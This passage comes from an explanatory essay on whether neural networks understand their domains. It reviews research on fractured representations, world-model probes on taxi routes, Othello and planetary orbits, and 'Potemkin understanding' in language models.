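| Conceptual | Different descriptions or appearances of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
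| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Recall of facts in language models, and Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many facts, by way of a rule that generates them | The rotation method for clock arithmetic |

A network could store a fact in the middle tier as a connection between activations. In a simplified example, one activation stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and another, in a later layer, stands for being in San Francisco. If training gives the connection between them a large weight, activating the first will activate the second. Other connections could link the bridge to its opening in 1937 and to its designer, Joseph Strauss. Real networks spread each of these properties over many units, but researchers have confirmed by altering activations that particular layers add facts like these when the network processes a name.

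A circuit called an induction head comes close to the top tier. If a text mentions Marie Curie and "Marie" appears again later, the circuit makes "Curie" more likely to follow. An early component marks "Curie" as the word that came after "Marie", and a later one detects that mark when "Marie" reappears. The circuit works equally well on random strings of tokens, so it carries out a general procedure that doesn't depend on any fact about Curie. Beckmann and Queloz do not count it as principled understanding because it does not connect facts.

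Their best evidence for the top tier comes from a tiny network with a single task, and the evidence from commercial models is more mixed. In one striking case they cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line by rotating its representation of how many characters it has already written. But they conclude that language models generally contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages to general rules, which run in parallel and together produce the output.

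An experiment by Merullo and colleagues supports this view. They measured how much a model's average error rose when they slightly changed different weights. Changing weights that many inputs rely on affects the average more than changing weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the components with small effects, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given. Recitation and reasoning therefore seem to depend on partly different components of the same model.

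A model may contain a principled mechanism that doesn't determine its answer. Researchers found a circuit in language models that assesses whether an argument is valid from its form alone, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the statements can override it. A model may accept a valid argument about apples and fruit but reject one of the same form whose premises about apples are absurd. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that good performance alone cannot show whether a model relies on a unifying principle or many shortcuts.

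People also take shortcuts, such as judging an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz accept that human thinking is full of shortcuts, but they argue that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases, whereas language models seem to have only scattered checks of this kind. Most of their evidence concerns what happens inside a network as it produces one token. A model that writes a long chain of reasoning can correct its first answer along the way, so the contrast with people may be weaker for such models.

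### Two networks and one skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that even when two networks behave identically, it matters which has the tidier mechanism. Their example is two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, so applying it to every point produces the whole picture.

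The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by looking at 15 at a time and choosing the ones they liked as parents. The software then made random changes to the networks behind those pictures, sometimes adding new units. This process produced a picture of a skull, though nobody had set out to draw one. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues took the same arrangement of units, gave it random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

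Drawing each unit's activations as a picture shows how the networks differ internally. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The other network's activations are disorderly, with no overall symmetry until the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened or closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the other network, every change distorted the picture in a meaningless way. They chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, and released the full set so others could check their selection.

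They call the second network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because several disconnected mechanisms handle a single regularity, as if the two halves of the skull were unrelated. Mechanisms that should be independent also interfere with each other, which makes it entangled. In an image generator, for example, adjusting the units that control hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

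They attribute this to the order in which the Picbreeder network acquired its regularities. Its ancestors produced symmetrical pictures long before they produced a skull, so later changes built on the symmetry. A network trained towards a fixed picture has no such history. In an earlier experiment that supports this explanation, researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary software to reproduce its pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were larger and more cluttered than the originals. Having a target may therefore matter more than the method of changing the weights.

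We should be cautious about what the skull shows, for two reasons. The network was trained on only one picture, so nothing in its data would have rewarded it for representing symmetry as a general property of skulls. Changing a weight also doesn't test how well a network performs its task, and we don't judge a person's understanding of faces by altering one connection in their brain. Kumar and colleagues reply that learning consists of changing weights, so a network whose picture falls apart at every change will have difficulty building on what it has learned. This is plausible, but it concerns a network's ability to learn something new more than its grasp of what it already represents.

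### Are large models fractured?

Kumar and colleagues leave open whether large language models have the same problem. Their simplest evidence comes from asking GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers. Its answer was 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, its answer was 10 every time. They take this to show that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for counting different things.

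GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned a single procedure for adding up objects, or just enough separate procedures to cover the usual cases. The skull shows that either could produce perfect output. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such fractures would be most harmful at the frontiers of knowledge, where there are few examples to learn from.

Their evidence from GPT-4o is less convincing. The model could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. The tasks differ slightly, though, because replacing "I" with "you" creates pressure to change "am" to "are". A model with a single replacement procedure might fail for that reason alone. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues more generally that fractured representations are a systematic result of training a network to fit data, but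 its argument is mathematical and it includes no experiments.

It would be better to test for shared machinery directly. If researchers altered the mechanism a model uses to count pencils and its count of chickens changed in the same way, the two tasks would probably share a mechanism. Some recent work on numbers addresses similar questions. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) concerns whether the units behind arithmetic shortcuts work the same way for sums written as symbols, text and code. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) describes a numerical representation shared across different kinds of input and operations. This would count against the most extreme form of fracture, although a model could still apply separate shortcuts to a shared representation.

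### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn thinks a network can have real understanding in spite of such fractures. He defines "systematic understanding" deliberately thinly, so that the definition can apply to people, machines and even organisations. A system understands some property of a thing to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains a model that is good enough for the purpose.
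- The model tracks the property without merely memorising examples.
- Stable links connect parts of the model to parts of the thing.
- The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn tests for memorisation by changing details that should make no difference. A network that recognises cats, for example, should still do so against a new background. By his definition, a network understands more if it can handle a wider range of such changes and represents the regularity more compactly. The definition does not require a model of causes, so a good forecaster who relied on a barometer could meet it. He mentions causal understanding as a stronger kind but does not develop it.

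Whether a system meets the third and fourth conditions depends heavily on what counts as part of the system. Freeborn trains a network to assign a number to each point in space, so that the points with value zero form a ring-shaped surface. The learned surface has exactly one hole, and he concludes that the system understands this fact about the ring. But a separate program extracts the surface and counts its holes. Freeborn treats that program as part of the system in one passage and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the network has a model from which somebody else can work out the number of holes.

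Another example shows how much a designer can contribute. Freeborn trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. It captured the rhythm of the planet's movements but did not represent an orbit. The other could only adjust the shape, size and timing of an ellipse around the Sun. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. The second system's model was far more unified, largely because Freeborn had built Kepler's main idea into it.

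His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that networks often achieve systematic understanding, but in a form that typically falls short of the scientific ideal of explaining many things with a few explicit principles. He lists five ways it falls short.

| Form of fracture | What it means | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic misalignment | The network's internal variables differ from the natural ones for the subject | Othello discs stored as "mine" and "yours" |
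| Non-reducibility | Many local rules do the work of a few general ones | Arithmetic by heuristics |
| Local fracturing | A small, irrelevant change can switch the network to a different rule | GPT-3 counting pencils and chickens |
| Dependence on proxies | The network relies on something that only happens to go with the property | Rulers as a sign of cancer |
| Representational fragmentation | Separate factors are mixed together across many units | The trained skull network |

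The first of these seems the least serious, because a network's variables can suit its task better than the ones people would choose. "Mine" and "yours" are arguably more natural than black and white for working out which moves are legal.

Freeborn gives three reasons to expect fractures. Large networks have enough capacity for them, since a network that generalises well from real data can also memorise random labels. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it may reach a workable set of shortcuts before a general rule. Once the shortcuts work well enough, there is little pressure to replace them. Weight decay supplied that pressure in the clock networks, which also had an unusually simple rule to find.

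These reasons persuasively explain why fractures could be common, but they do not show how common they are. Most of Freeborn's own examples are successes, and his evidence for fractures comes largely from other people's studies. He also says that networks can develop deeper understanding in the right conditions, so a single unified network would not refute him. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need a way to measure fracture and a broad sample of networks and tasks. Freeborn leaves applying the hypothesis to language models for later work.

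### Human knowledge is piecemeal too

One objection is that people's knowledge is fractured too, and Freeborn accepts this. A physicist catches a ball without using Newton's laws, and would probably miss it on the Moon. Chess grandmasters rely heavily on recognising patterns they cannot fully put into words. The experiments on zips and can openers suggest that people's knowledge of everyday devices is patchier than they think. If understanding required a compact set of principles, people would understand very little.

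The objection succeeds against the argument that a network understands nothing because it uses shortcuts. Many accounts of understanding do not require compactness. By Woodward's measure, a patchwork of shortcuts that correctly answers a range of what-if questions provides understanding over that range, though the range may be narrow or have many gaps.

But people can repair some of their fractures. Kumar and colleagues compare this to owning two maps and suddenly realising that they show the same place. A person can then join the maps without visiting the place again, but Kumar and colleagues see no clear equivalent in how language models learn. People do this less often than the comparison suggests. Strevens's physics student, for example, never connected her block with the ladder, although the same principle applies to both.

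Even if people and networks were equally fractured, their fractures would probably be in different places. Teachers know from long experience where students go wrong, so they can set an exam on blocks and ladders and infer a lot from a high mark. They don't test whether a person who can add up pencils can also add up chickens, because people who can do one can do the other, but assuming the same of GPT-3 would have been wrong.

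## Tests of how networks extrapolate to new tasks

Gaps in a network's understanding may not show up on its training task, so researchers also test networks on tasks that differ from it, sometimes only slightly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this with taxi directions in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024).

### Directions without a coherent map

Researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "east". The networks learned to predict the next move without receiving the map. On new trips, a network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

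A network with an accurate map should also accept the same onward moves after either of two routes to the same corner, because both routes leave a driver with the same options. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. They also tested distinction, whether the network recognises onward moves that are possible in one situation but not in another. They then added detours by replacing some of the network's moves with other legal moves chosen at random.

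| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next move is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each move | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
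| Valid routes with a 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

Random routes probably worked better because a network trained only on the best routes has no examples of what to do after a wrong turn. But even the network trained on random routes had no coherent map. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the streets implied by 6,400 of its routes, they needed streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Occasional random errors could also distort a map, so they drew another from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's. That map was much closer to the real one.

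Accuracy on the next move can hide such problems because many situations allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each holding up to 1,000 discs, and is played until the board is full. Because a column stays legal until it fills up, a program that ignored the board and picked columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

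Zhong, Liao and colleagues (*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, 2026) later trained networks to predict several moves ahead. This made the networks' activations more alike for routes that lead to the same future, but it could also teach them impossible shortcuts. In a small example, a network saw only the paths A–C–E and B–D–E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a link from A to D, which was in neither path. Zhong and colleagues reduced such errors by penalizing the network when it wrongly predicted its own later activations. On the taxi task, this also made the network more robust to disturbances.

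### The inductive bias probe

A network that finds its way around a detour is still giving directions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) went further and trained networks on quite different tasks to see what they would carry over. Their test relies on inductive bias, the kind of function a learner tends to choose when several fit its data. After the numbers 1, 2, 4, one learner might predict 8 and another 7. The data allow both, so the prediction reveals the learner's inductive bias.

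Someone with a model of a domain should extrapolate in terms of that model. Suppose an Othello player learns that certain positions win a prize, with no explanation of why. The player will probably assume that the prize depends on the position, and so expect the same prize if a different order of moves leads to it. Vafa and colleagues test networks for the same tendency:

1. They choose a world model to test for, which assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
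2. They make up a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state. For example, they might label each board 0 or 1 by coin toss.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, which means that they continue its training on the new task.
4. They record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
5. They repeat this with many datasets and check whether the predictions follow the state.

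The coin tosses leave no correct answer for a board that the dataset did not include, so Vafa and colleagues do not score accuracy. They compare the predictions with each other instead. Write φ(x) for the state that input x leads to, and m(x) for the fine-tuned network's prediction. The two scores are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs:

R-IB = the chance that m(x) = m(x′), when φ(x) = φ(x′)

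D-IB = 1 − the chance that m(x) = m(x′), when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer for inputs that lead to the same state (respecting states), and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers for inputs that lead to different states (distinguishing states).

### Four inputs and a frog

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes the simplest version of the test using a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves, and the network receives only the calls. Suppose there are five pads and the frog starts on pad 1. Input A ("right, stay") and input B ("stay, right") both lead to pad 2. Input C ("right, right") and input D ("stay, right, right") both lead to pad 3.

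The table shows invented predictions from a network after fine-tuning on each of four datasets, which together cover every way of labelling the two pads.

| Labels in the dataset | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad 2 is 1, pad 3 is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pad 2 is 1, pad 3 is 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pad 2 is 0, pad 3 is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pad 2 is 0, pad 3 is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For R-IB, we compare A with B and C with D. A and B match in three of the four rows and C and D match in all four, so R-IB is 7/8, or 0.875. For D-IB, we compare each of A and B with each of C and D, which gives four comparisons per row and 16 in all. The predictions differ in two comparisons in the second row and in all four in the third, so D-IB is 6/16, or 0.375.

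A network that followed the pads perfectly would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.5, because the two pads share a label in half the datasets. Vafa and colleagues therefore report rescaled scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On that scale, the example network scores 2 × 0.875 − 1 = 0.75 for R-IB and 2 × 0.375 = 0.75 for D-IB.

A perfect score on just one of the two measures is easy to get. A network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, while one that answered by coin toss would have a perfect D-IB and an R-IB of 0. A network might also track only which calls are legal. From either pad 2 or pad 3, the frog can go left, go right or stay, so this network would treat all four inputs alike. It would never predict an illegal call, but its D-IB here would be 0.

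### A network trained on orbits

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. This predicted their positions very accurately, but it did not explain why they move that way, and it was no help with cannonballs. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that also covers cannonballs. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

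F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would move from something like Kepler's knowledge to something like Newton's.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and turned the positions of the planets into a training set of 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Planets move only a little between observations, so repeating the last position also works fairly well, but its average squared error was about 6,000 times larger than the network's.

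The network did badly on the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the network's predictions and got a different formula each time.

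| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these makes physical sense, and three of them leave out distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave the true states to a very simple prediction program and analysed its output in the same way, they recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

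They conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion may be too specific, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a formula search returns the best formula it finds even when no simple formula fits. The results show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law or any other simple law, but they do not show that the network contained five laws.

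The network also had a harder task than the simple program, which received the masses directly. A planet is so much lighter than its star that its path hardly depends on its own mass, just as heavy and light stones fall at the same rate. Almost nothing can therefore be learned about the planet's mass from its orbit, although the force is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the network two true force values from each test orbit, so that it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The network failed again, this time predicting a force proportional to m₁/e^r.

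They ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 times, along with the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most results were poor. Newton's law was surely in the models' training text, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. The models may have failed to recognise that the law applied, much as Strevens's physics student failed to connect her block with the ladder.

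### Scores on lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to lily pads and Othello, using five types of network. For comparison, they fine-tuned networks of each type from random weights, without first training them on frog calls or games. The table gives the rescaled scores, with the untrained network first and the trained one second.

| Network | Five lily pads, R-IB | Five lily pads, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
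|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

The high D-IB scores of untrained networks are not evidence of knowledge. On Othello, the untrained RNN scored 0.99 for D-IB and 0.23 for R-IB, close to what coin-tossing would produce. Training on frog calls clearly helped every type of network except the transformer, whose R-IB rose but whose D-IB fell. On Othello, training left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, even though 99.9% of its predicted moves were legal.

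D-IB may be too strict for Othello because it treats any two different boards as unrelated, however similar they are. A person who knew that one position won a prize might reasonably guess that a position with one disc changed would win it too, and this would lower their D-IB. The objection does not apply to R-IB, because the same board should get the same answer however the players reached it. Both scores also depend on how much data the researchers use for fine-tuning. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and its R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

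Training on games also helped with more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to predict which colour had more discs on the board, the one trained on games was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. It must have learned something useful about the board from the games, although its R-IB and D-IB were no better than the untrained transformer's. Vafa and colleagues point out that networks with a better balance of the two scores tended to do better on such tasks, but they compared only five types of network.

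### Enough of the board for legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that these networks extrapolate from something simpler than the board, and group together boards with the same legal moves, like the network that cannot distinguish pad 2 from pad 3. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, where the transformer scored 0.46, and for pairs whose legal moves differed, where it scored 0.63. The other four types of network also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, as did all five types on lily pads.

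Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when a network got some squares wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the true board. They conclude that the network often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. This is only a tendency, since a network that tracked only legal moves would have scored about 0 on the first kind of pair.

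### Why probes still find the whole board

Earlier researchers had read nearly every square of the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and had changed its moves by editing those activations. This is compatible with poor scores on the inductive bias probe, because R-IB and D-IB depend on which information most influences how the network learns something new from about a hundred examples. A network could represent all 64 squares and still be influenced more by the order of the moves.

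Vafa and colleagues' earlier work supports this reading. Their 2024 study also applied the compression and distinction tests to Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and kept playing almost perfectly after detours, so its internal board was evidently good enough for predicting moves even when games took unexpected turns. The network trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours.

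Networks may also represent some squares better than others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn explain why in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026). Training rewards predicting the next move, so it directly favours information about squares that affect which moves are currently legal. A disc in a distant corner may have no such effect, but training can still favour it indirectly. Later predictions draw on activations from earlier moves, so storing information about the disc now may help ten moves later. The network also uses the same weights at every move, so calculations it has learned for positions where the corner matters will run in positions where it doesn't.

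Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each of these influences contributed to an Othello network's representation of each square. On their scale, the combined influence was between 12 and 19 for squares that affected the next legal moves. For the other squares, it was between 4 and 10, and they could not distinguish the direct influence from zero. An Othello network can therefore contain a readable board but represent squares that don't affect the next legal moves more weakly. Those are the squares that distinguish boards with the same legal moves.

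### From ellipses to forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure on orbits partly to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and given each bin its own token. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so the lists for neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those for distant bins. The network has to learn which bins are close together.

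Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of positions. A linear probe that read the coordinates from the tokens' lists of numbers had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network with such a poor map cannot work out distances, and so cannot work out gravity. But this network also predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have had accurate information about them in some form. Liu and colleagues accept that it might have stored a better map in a way that a linear probe cannot read.

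In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and offsetting that increase takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins gives a better map but less precise positions.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that when such a network makes each prediction from its previous ones, small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with errors. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that received numbers predicted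 orbits better than networks that received bins.

These networks represented different quantities depending on how many past positions they could use. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the gravitational force and the quantities that describe an ellipse, such as its length and width.

| What the probe reads | R² with 100 past positions | R² with 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |
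| Shape and direction of the ellipse | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues call the network given 100 positions Keplerian, because it seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, and they call the network given two positions Newtonian. To predict well from only two positions, a network must correct for the Sun's pull, and that correction is proportional to the force. In the simulations' units, the Sun's pull at distance r produces an acceleration of 1/r², and the time between positions is 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.980, −0.199). With no force, it would repeat its last movement and arrive at (1.020, 0.199). The Sun's pull moves it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 closer to the Sun, to (0.980, 0.199), the next point on the circle.

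The Keplerian network was the better predictor. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Training on prediction alone would therefore favour Kepler's approach if the network could use a long history. They obtained the Newtonian network by limiting the history to two positions. This limit is a much weaker hint than giving the network the law, but they chose it because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions.

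The simulations were also simpler than Vafa and colleagues'. They used a single time-step and one planet, with a star whose mass never changed, so the network did not have to infer any masses. The linear probes show that the force can be read from the network. They do not show whether the network would use the force if it were fine-tuned for another task, which was what Vafa and colleagues tested. Vafa told MIT that his team was asking whether AI systems have already moved from prediction to world models, not whether they can. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that a transformer can make that move in suitable conditions.

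### When the test changes the network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe to read the force from the unchanged network. On unfamiliar orbits, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict force, its predictions correlated with the true force at only 0.05.

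Fine-tuning had weakened the network's information about speed and distance but not about mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. They also searched for a formula to fit the linear probe's readings and found one with a 1/r² term, as in Newton's law, plus an extra term. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, so this network's information about force was much less exact than that in Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network.

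Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In one of Internò and colleagues' experiments, networks predicted a simulated supernova badly, and linear probes found hardly any information about its energy. Full fine-tuning still produced energy predictions with a correlation of 0.71, apparently because the network learned the task during the test.

These results weaken the inference that a network has no information about force if it predicts forces poorly. They are consistent with the narrower finding that the orbit network failed to build on that information when it learned a new task. It is hard to say how much this failure should count against understanding. A student who forgot the law of gravity whenever a new problem came up would not get much credit for knowing it, but fine-tuning changes a network's weights, which is more drastic than giving a student a problem to solve.

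### What failure on one postulated model shows

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe requires researchers to specify a world model in advance. A low score is evidence that the network does not extrapolate according to that model, but the network may have a different one. For example, Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network might well fail a test for Newtonian mechanics, although it represents the shape of an orbit almost perfectly.

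An ellipse is also real structure by Freeborn's test, because it compresses the data and holds for new positions. A list of 100 positions contains 200 numbers, but if the star's mass is known, four numbers can describe the same orbit: its size, how elongated it is, which way it points, and where the planet started. By this standard, a network that has found the ellipse has found something true about planets, and most people would say that Kepler understood something about them.

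We can use either an ellipse or a law of force to predict where a planet will be next year, but we need the law to work out how its orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier, or if a collision knocked the planet sideways. Because the law lets us answer more what-if questions, the Newtonian network is the better candidate for understanding by Woodward's measure, even though it predicts ordinary orbits less accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that handling radically new cases requires knowledge of mechanisms. Researchers could test this by deflecting a planet partway through a sequence. A network that calculates forces would need only two positions after the collision to predict the next one, while a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would be mixing positions from two different orbits.

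Another approach is to check a system's predictions against its own later representations. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, did this with three kinds of agent that contain a world model by design. The agents had simple tasks, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart and keeping it there. Each agent can represent the present situation, s, and predict how that representation will change after an action, a. Write r for the function that turns a situation into a representation, f for what really happens, and f̂ for the agent's prediction. The model is faithful only if

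f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

so that predicting the next representation gives the same result as waiting for the next situation and representing that. The researchers do not need to know what the representation means to check this.

None of the agents solved its task by modelling the dynamics accurately. Two of the three kinds earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the agents learned from images, their predictions for the cart and pole drifted from the true path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, partly because the agents represented speeds less accurately than positions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the parts of an agent that choose its actions may rely on shortcuts or compensate for the faulty model. This is consistent with the theorem that general agents must contain world models, which applies to agents that can pursue a wide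 range of goals, because these agents had only one goal each.

Even this test needs a postulated model. An agent that represented every situation by the same numbers would predict its own representations perfectly, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also used probes to check that positions and speeds could be read from the representations.

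## Tests of language models on concepts and causes

In the experiments on orbits and taxi routes, researchers trained the networks themselves, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They rarely know this about commercial language models. Most of the evidence about those models consists of test scores, often on exams meant for people. A high score is evidence of understanding only if other explanations are unlikely.

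### Why exams work for people

An exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions a teacher could ask about a subject, but teachers can still infer a lot from the result because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will make the same mistake about every haiku, so a single question can reveal the misunderstanding.

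Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a definition in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They define an interpretation of a concept as any way of sorting examples into correct and incorrect uses of it. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that people answer correctly only if they have the right interpretation. The invented example below shows how one question can be a keystone for people but not for a machine.

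| Interpretation | Frog poem, 5–7–5 | Frog poem, 5–8–5 | Tax poem, 5–7–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |
| The middle line has eight syllables | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| Any short poem about nature is a haiku | Haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| The syllable rule, but only for poems about nature | Haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |

If people only ever have one of the first three interpretations, the second poem is a keystone, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it. A machine with the fourth interpretation would also reject it but still be wrong about the tax poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

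So an exam designed for people reliably tests a machine only if the machine has no misunderstandings that the exam would miss. GPT-3's trouble with pencils and chickens suggests that machines may have such misunderstandings.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked the models to define each concept, treating a correct definition as a sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave the models three tasks that required using the concepts they had defined.

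| Task | What the model had to do | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Generate | Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues calculated the first rate by doubling the share of wrong answers. A model that guessed would misclassify half the examples, so a rate of 1 means no better than guessing.

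In one case reported by Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that it did not. The researchers argue that no human interpretation of the concept would produce this combination of answers.

The design leaves room for other explanations. Students can memorize definitions, so a correct definition is not very strong evidence of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by also requiring several correct classifications for a model to pass. With this stricter requirement, the models did only modestly better on further examples.

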